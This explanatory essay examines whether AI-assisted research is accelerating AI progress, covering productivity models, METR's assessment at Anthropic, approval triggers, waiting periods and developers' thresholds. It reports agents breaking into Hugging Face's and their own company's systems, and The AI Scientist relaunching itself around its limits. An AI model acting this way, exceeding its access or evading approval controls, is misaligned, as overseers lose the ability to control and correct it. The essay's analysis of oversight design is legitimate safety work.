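*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the company asks its agents to estimate how likely its next model is to be dangerous. There is no test set with the right answer, so the agents combine many smaller findings, and people can't reliably check all of them. The final estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The successes with weak supervisors and alignment failures don't answer this argument, because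 in both cases a program could score the result.

### Deciding to train and release

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meeting a goal it had set the previous autumn. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI's next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

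The two goals differ mostly in the first step on the list, choosing the problem. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to do to communicating the findings. All six grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that rate, if ten people work eight hours each, their agents run for about 248 hours. The figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, so an afternoon an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as an afternoon spent finding a bug.

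OpenAI's September report doesn't combine these measures into a self-improvement index. Vals AI, an outside company, publishes one called the *Vals RSI Index*. It scores how well models do the research involved in building a model, and compares them with published results and human work. Such an index can measure whether a model is able to do the research alone, but not whether a company lets it do so.

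Google DeepMind's statements are harder to compare because they use different terms. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems. That fits the looser definitions of the term and is consistent with people steering 88% of code changes a month earlier.

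None of these companies reports an AI system deciding by itself to train or release a major model. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On July 20 it also shut down a service that its training runs depended on, because agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

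In August, OpenAI restricted its new model Astra to more secure computers after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of reinforcement learning hardly changed.

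## Whether AI-assisted research makes AI progress accelerate

People still decide which models to train and release, but AI systems could speed up AI progress a great deal without taking over those decisions. The amount of code they write is a poor guide to whether they are speeding it up. A programmer may finish a task in an hour instead of a day while the team finds improvements only slightly sooner, because most of the team's time goes to work other than coding.

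Faster progress and accelerating progress are also different. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some test. If AI tools raise this to 20 points a year and it stays there, progress is faster but not accelerating. Progress accelerates if the yearly gain keeps rising, say to 20 points, then 40, then 80, as Good's intelligence explosion requires. People often use "acceleration" for both.

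### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share `p` of the work goes `s` times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 - p) + p / s)
```

Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with eight days of writing and fixing code and two days of waiting for a training run. If an agent makes the coding 8 times faster, the coding takes one day and the whole experiment takes three, which is 3.3 times faster. Doubling the coding speed again would save only half a day. Even if the coding took no time, the two-day wait would limit the overall speedup to 5 times. Similarly, AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the kernel accounted for a small part of that time.

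The law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but researchers change their mix of work when their tools get faster. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) quotes findings by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. Someone running five experiments at once also spends less time waiting, if there are enough chips for all five.

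### How developers judged their own speed

It can be hard to tell whether AI speeds up even a single task. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI tools on each task. Tasks took about 20% longer with the tools, but the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

Those tools are long out of date, and METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who joined, and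 it couldn't reliably measure the time per task when a developer ran several agents at once.

The refusals show that developers value the tools much more than they did, but the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down. Surveys have the same problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

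### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's count of eight times as much code per day doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out in mid-2026 how much more research it implies, in an analysis with which some METR colleagues disagree. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and uses a standard formula from economics called a Cobb-Douglas function:

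```
research output = code^0.5 * other_work^0.5
```

If the amount of code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is the same gain as if each researcher did everything about 2.8 times faster, including thinking and going to meetings.

Amdahl's law gives a lower answer. If half the work is coding, faster coding can never make research more than twice as fast. The answers differ because the Cobb-Douglas formula, unlike Amdahl's law, assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of anything else, up to a point, as when a researcher tests five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

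Kwa argues for the second view based on how much code researchers wrote. If extra code were useless without more of the other work, sensible researchers would have stopped at about twice as much code and spent the time they saved on the other work. Researchers actually wrote eight times as much, so the extra code must have been worth something to them. The estimate stays close to 2.8 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

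The weak point is the eightfold figure, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.83, near the middle of that range, the eightfold rise is equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise, and the researchers are about twice as productive. People also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code to draw a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. If half of the remaining code were worthless, the real increase would be 2.2-fold and the gain in research output only about 1.5-fold. Some researchers may also be writing more code because it has become more fun, which would undermine the assumption that they spend their time sensibly.

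Kwa replies that wordier code can't explain most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. This reply is weaker against the worry about worthless code, because people will write more of it as code gets easier to produce. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5, and anything from 1.5 to 3 seems defensible.

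### From faster researchers to better models

Researchers who work 2.8 times faster don't improve models 2.8 times faster, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rough conversion:

```
algorithm_progress = researcher_speed^0.55 * computing_power^0.45
AI_progress        = 2/3 * algorithm_progress + 1/3
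```

All the quantities are multiples of what they would have been without AI's help. The second line reflects Greenblatt's guess that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Putting Kwa's estimate into these formulas gives the following results:

| What increases | By how much | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
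| Code per person | 8 times | Anthropic's count |
| Researcher speed | 2.8 times | The new code is as useful as the old |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.8 times | Computing power for experiments is no greater than it would have been |
| AI progress | 1.5 times | Two thirds of progress comes from algorithms |

The estimated speedup depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt uses the example of a staff that works 4 times faster, the typical answer when Anthropic surveyed its employees about Claude Mythos Preview. Under his formula, AI progress would then be 1.75 times faster. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for researcher speed somewhat plausible, which would make progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times faster, respectively.

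Greenblatt doubted that the staff were 4 times faster, and guessed 1.55 times. He and Anthropic also disagreed widely about how much help it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought it would take about ten times the gain it had observed, which would mean a staff working 40 times faster if the survey answers are taken literally. By Greenblatt's formula, 5.3 times faster would be enough.

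### A model of the feedback loop

Whether progress goes on getting faster depends on how much each gain helps with the next. A simple model from the economics of growth has one equation:

```
dA/dt = k * A^(1 - β) * R^λ
```

`A` is the capability of AI systems, `R` is research effort, and `k` is a constant. The exponent `λ` measures the returns to effort. If `λ` is 0.5, quadrupling effort doubles the speed of progress. The exponent `β` measures how much harder new ideas become to find as AI improves. If `β` is 0.5, quadrupling `A` halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

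While people do the research, `R` grows about as fast as companies can hire. If both exponents are 0.5, tools that give a one-time fourfold increase in everyone's effort would at first double the growth of `A`. But the remaining problems get harder as AI improves, so the boost fades as `A` approaches four times the level it would otherwise have reached. Progress stays at the faster pace only if the help from AI keeps increasing.

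Now suppose AI does all the research and `R` rises in proportion to `A`. The equation becomes:

```
percentage growth of A = k * A^(λ - β)
```

Growth speeds up only if `λ` is larger than `β`. In the table, capability takes 12 months to double the first time in both cases.

| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
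| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 78 months |

Both loops are fully automatic and recursive, and both continue without limit. In the slow one, each improved AI system builds the next, but each takes longer to build than the last. In the fast one, the doublings get short enough that infinitely many would fit into about five years and four months. That can't happen, so some limit missing from the equation would have to stop it.

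It is hard to tell which exponent is larger because a company's research effort and its models' abilities rise together. The same history can fit high returns with problems that get harder quickly, or low returns with problems that get harder slowly. Companies also haven't yet reached the case in the table, where `R` rises in proportion to `A`, because people still choose the problems and judge the results.

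### Limited computing power

The strongest objection to the fast case is that research needs computing power as well as labour. Even a million automated researchers could do little without chips to run experiments on. In Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55. If AI supplies all the labour but computing power stays fixed, `R` grows only as `A^0.55`, which reduces an effective `λ` of 0.8 to 0.44. That is below the `β` of 0.5, so the fast case becomes a slow one, with successive doublings taking 12, 12.5, 13 and 13.6 months, and so on.

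But computing power isn't fixed. Kwa estimates that it currently triples each year. At that rate, progress in the example would speed up again, though part of the acceleration would come from companies buying chips, which is outside the loop. Companies can't triple their spending every year forever, and if the supply of chips or electricity stopped growing, further progress from the loop would depend on what AI could do with existing hardware.

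AI could get a fair amount more research out of the same chips by writing faster training code, stopping hopeless experiments early or learning more from small models. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, for example, recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A saving that small won't remove the limit on computing power, but the equation with fixed computing power leaves out all such savings.

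The objection is most serious if labour and computing power can't replace each other at all, because extra automated researchers would add nothing once every chip was busy with a worthwhile experiment. Greenblatt thinks his formula is roughly right for increases of up to about 30-fold and may be quite wrong beyond that. People most want to apply the formula to a full intelligence explosion, but it is least reliable there because the increases would be much larger.

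*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so outsiders cannot check how thoroughly METR looked or what it ruled out.

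### When an agent runs out of useful changes

An agent's progress could also level off even with plenty of computing power. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) considers an agent that keeps revising its own work, whose quality is between 0 and 1. If the quality starts at 0.6, all future gains can total at most 0.4. The agent could gain 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05 and so on forever, but at a steady 0.05 per round it would reach the maximum in eight rounds. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero as long as the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes.

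This is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether the set stays fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think an agent could enlarge it by rewriting its harness, even with frozen weights. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, and could then check code changes that it couldn't check before. They assume that frozen weights eventually limit improvement, but the gains could grow for a while before then. Someone who checks only whether the weights have changed could miss this growth.

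Adding agents doesn't raise the limit either. Choosing the best of several agents' answers reaches the best agent's limit sooner but doesn't exceed it. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks. But in a test with 30 agents built on models from one family, most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, and all 30 failed on at least one.

The evidence that real agents level off is weaker than the mathematics. When agents revised their solutions to 55 real bug reports over four rounds, the gains shrank towards zero, but by then the unsolved problems were also fewer and harder. In 401 real coding sessions, the amount of code changed between saved versions fell steadily. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the pattern may have nothing to do with AI. A better test would keep the model fixed and add tools one at a time. Bobadilla-Suarez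 and colleagues describe such an experiment but haven't run it.

A fixed ceiling would fit Weco's ignition test, in which both editors finished with nearly the same grade. It limits a whole company much less, because each new model can bring a new ceiling. Whether the company's progress accelerates still depends on whether better models open up new ideas faster than the remaining ideas get harder, which in the feedback model means comparing `λ` and `β`.

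### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October, and their combined hours equaled those of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models, as Brinsa notes.

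The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

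When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and put Anthropic's speed-up closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with their models could be misleading and Anthropic's speed-up would remain closer to 1.9.

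METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear goals and checkable results) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors were more important in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

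In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. Even if they were accurate, they would be consistent with models improving twice as fast, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for a training run. METR also reports that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

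Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Without the redacted evidence, readers have to decide how far to trust METR. In its favour, METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague check that person's work. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

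Anthropic doesn't seem to have pushed METR towards a high estimate of the speed-up. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

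### Other reasons for the steeper line

The trend line gets steeper in October 2025, but that doesn't show what caused the change. Responding to METR in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation other than AI-assisted research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024 but showed a similar change in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later.

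This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and the public data can't rule it out. It is harder to reconcile with METR's belief that AI accounts for most of the speed-up now, but METR's reasons for that belief are redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's related caution that Anthropic's progress before the change may have been unusually slow.

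Someone looking only at released models could also argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make this harder to believe and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the line after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, some of the apparent speed-up could have come from one unusually good model.

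A total can also accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew.

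METR compares the average pace of progress in two periods, so its result is evidence that progress got faster but only weak evidence that the pace is still rising. This difference matters a great deal for forecasts. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

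Cotra also works backwards from METR's figure. Doubling overall progress through research alone would require algorithms to improve about 2 to 3 times faster. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Keeping up the pace as ideas get harder to find would take more, perhaps 10 times. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times in the Slack polls.

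The match is less impressive than it looks because the polls are poor evidence. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter was also much lower, at 2.5 to 2.8. AI's help may have grown very quickly over the summer, or code may be a poor measure of it, since Kwa's calculation assumed that AI helped only with code. Or Anthropic's progress may have depended less on AI than Cotra supposes, either because the pace hasn't quite doubled or because other factors contributed more to the increase.

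### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to its increased computing power and investment, Decrypt reported.

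That seems to conflict with the remark by Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in late November, that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its gains. So much is unlikely to have changed in a few weeks. Both statements could be true, because AI could be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. In the feedback model, research effort has to keep rising just to hold growth steady as ideas get harder to find. If AI supplied most of the extra effort in 2026, Google's index could have followed the same straight line as before, whereas without AI it would have started to flatten.

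The same index would also look steady if AI's help had made little difference. The share of code that AI writes can't settle which explanation is right, since AI could be writing code that people would otherwise have written just as well. Google's and Anthropic's results also don't have to agree. The companies use different indexes, and one may have found better uses for its agents or had more researchers whose main problem was writing code.

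## What a trigger would have to control to limit self-improvement

If AI systems keep speeding up AI research, the people who run them may want a way to limit the pace. A developer could adopt "execute only when triggered" as a rule and word it so that it limits self-improvement, though the phrase sets no limit when it merely describes how a system runs.

### Wording the rule

Suppose Ben's company has a coding agent that improves its own harness. The simplest rule, that the agent runs only when triggered, doesn't limit this, because the trigger could be a clock or the agent's own last run. So the company requires a person to start each run.

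One instruction from Ben can still lead to millions of model calls if runs are allowed to start other runs. Each approval therefore needs a limit, in calls, chip-hours or dollars, that covers both the approved run and everything it starts. If a run with a limit of 1,000 calls starts two others, all three share those 1,000 calls.

The agent must also not be able to schedule its own runs, raise its budget or edit the rule. Otherwise it could bypass the limit even by accident, as The AI Scientist showed when it relaunched itself.

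Even a fixed budget of 1,000 calls leaves room for several rounds of improvement by versions nobody has examined. The company can close this gap by requiring a new decision whenever a new version is about to take over the improving. The rule is then:

```
allow a run only if:
    a person approved it
    the approval has budget left, counting every run it led to
    the version running is the version the person approved
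```

A program can check all of these, but not whether the person understood what they were approving. For example, a reviewer who looked only at R-Zero's own rewards would have had little reason to refuse its harmful fourth round.

### Four places to put the trigger

A laboratory could require approval for every agent action, every experiment, every large training run, or every new model it wants to use for research. In a hypothetical laboratory, producing one new model takes a million agent actions, 2,000 experiments and one large training run. The laboratory has fifty reviewers who can each read carefully for six hours a day, a total of 300 hours.

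| What needs approval | Approvals per model | Review time for each | Working days of review | With ten times as many actions and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 1,000,000 | 1 minute | 56 | 556 |
| Each experiment | 2,000 | 2 hours | 13 | 133 |
| The training run | 1 | 600 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Using the new model for research | 1 | 3,000 hours | 10 | 10 |

Approving each action gives the closest control, but it puts the whole laboratory in Ana's position. Actions and experiments need more approvals as the agents do more work. The number of approvals for training runs and new models grows only with the number of models, so those triggers remain workable when the agents get much faster.

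The drawback is that each approval then covers a lot of work. The decision to train depends on the results of all 2,000 experiments, and 600 hours of review allows 18 minutes for each. With 20,000 experiments, it would allow less than two minutes. The reviewers would have to rely on summaries, which the agents would probably write.

The last row describes the step that makes self-improvement a loop, because the improved system is about to carry out the next improvement. A laboratory that could use only one trigger should put it at that step.

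The rule would have to cover more than new models, however, because Weco's seven accepted rewrites all used the same underlying model. Exempting small improvements would leave a similar gap, since ten improvements of 5% compound to 63%.

### When the work outruns the reviewers

The fifty reviewers can review 150 experiments a day at two hours per experiment. If the agents propose 200 a day, the backlog grows by 50 each day, and after 30 working days 1,500 experiments are waiting.

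The laboratory can make the agents wait for review, in which case faster agents don't speed up the work, or it can shorten the reviews. At 1,500 proposals a day, each gets 12 minutes, and at 15,000 it gets just over one. Approval has then become a formality without anyone deciding that it should, even though a person still approves every experiment and the log looks the same as before.

Hiring more human reviewers helps only until the agents speed up again. AI reviewers, like the one Anthropic uses for code, can keep up and are useful as a filter, but if a change needs only their approval, people no longer control the trigger.

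Anthropic warned investors in its November securities filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work, to the point where people may struggle to understand and control those processes (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic limited both a training run and the use of new models. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier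 model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait could grow over time, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

Six weeks sounds like the bigger measure, but a repeated wait can matter more. Imagine that research on the next model takes 100 days, and that each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Nothing could keep halving like this for long, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

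| Rule | Time to produce ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 200 days |
| One six-week delay | 242 days |
| A 14-day wait after each model | 340 days |
| A 60-day wait after each model | 800 days |

The single delay adds 42 days however fast research becomes. The wait recurs with every model, so each new generation takes at least 14 days.

In a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, so researchers can presumably apply whatever they discover in the meantime to the postponed run.

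If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions. Delays of roughly one and two waiting periods suggest that the group's model has far fewer distinct generations than the ten in the table.

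Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with the 2 to 3 days, because a company can fall behind a rival on one model while dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

A waiting period alone also falls short of the rule Ben's company needed. It gives people time to examine the new model, but unless someone has to approve the model at the end, the loop restarts after 14 days even if nobody does anything.

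### Separating routine work from recursion

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a longer wait as one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and pacing the frontier of AI. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply to models "with significantly greater capabilities".

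Such a law has to specify which uses of AI it covers. In the passages of the essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI makes the mathematical operations on chips more efficient or writes code to filter data, which companies have had it do for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of building successors in this way and that no company should let it happen.

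Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations are a sensible focus because the same work can be routine in one and recursive in another. AlphaEvolve's work is routine when it speeds up a kernel and Google's engineers decide whether to use it. The process would become recursive, even if the code were identical, if the faster kernel went straight into training a model that then rewrote the next kernel, with no decision in between.

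### The developers' thresholds

Companies have also named points at which they will add safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways of reaching its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

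In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each used to triple every year, for a combined yearly factor of 9. Doubling the pace of progress raises that factor to 81.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a "high" level for a model that helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and a "critical" level for full automation of AI research. A model also reaches the critical level if, for several months, it allows a generation's worth of progress to happen in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, though it doesn't specify by how much, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

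OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up would give a much later warning than Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, but OpenAI made a stronger promise, to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When its threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, test alignment systematically, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, and publish reports with outside review. None of this requires a person to approve the next model before it takes over research.

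Anthropic used to promise safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. It now says that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry, and promises to follow those recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

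### Crossing a threshold without noticing

On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner recounts that the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says this model doesn't appear to have met it. The report is about a single model, whereas the filing is about where the company's research is going.

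On October 26, the filing warned that Anthropic might not identify an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, the filing added that this had already happened.

METR's view that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by July 15 is tentative, since most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, lean towards thinking it hadn't. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately thought its estimate of just below two was more likely too high than too low. Cotra, speaking personally and without access to the unredacted evidence, concluded in early November that the company had already crossed the threshold.

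A speed-up of 1.97 carries practically the same risk as one of 2.03, and nobody can measure the difference. The bigger problem is that the evidence arrives late. A benchmark score reflects research that has already happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend may be a model or two past the point where it meant to act. Letting a company's expectations count, as Anthropic does, avoids this delay, but Zinner points out that outsiders then have to trust forecasts they can't see.

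Better tests would help, but the existing ones are becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, which left the company less sure that the risk from automated research was low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

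Lifland prefers to limit an input to AI research by capping the computing power that companies may use for it. Computing power is at least easier to measure than risk, because chips can be counted. Lifland rejects the alternative of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, which depends on judgements about capabilities and safety that are now very difficult to make.

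### Who checks the company

An outside reviewer can catch mistakes that a company misses. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

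The terms of such reviews matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its later study of acceleration, but that study was heavily redacted.

Amodei proposes that the law require every leading company to host evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. They could see whether the company was keeping to a waiting period, which customers couldn't. But evaluators who can only report don't control the trigger. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects the judgements to be disputed but supports this power because the alternative is to trust companies to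 weigh the risks of their own work.

### Competition, secrecy and lost benefits

The most common argument against slowing down is that somebody else won't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic made a related point in June, saying that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead (NewsTimes, *AI could soon improve without human intervention, Anthropic says*, 2026).

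Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to mean that its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, waiting could hurt Anthropic badly, so it has a strong reason to keep any wait short.

The longer the delay, the more competition matters. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A 14-day wait would use up very little of that lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of most office work by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up most of a six-month lead. Amodei replies that the United States can also slow China down, for example by restricting chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second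 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

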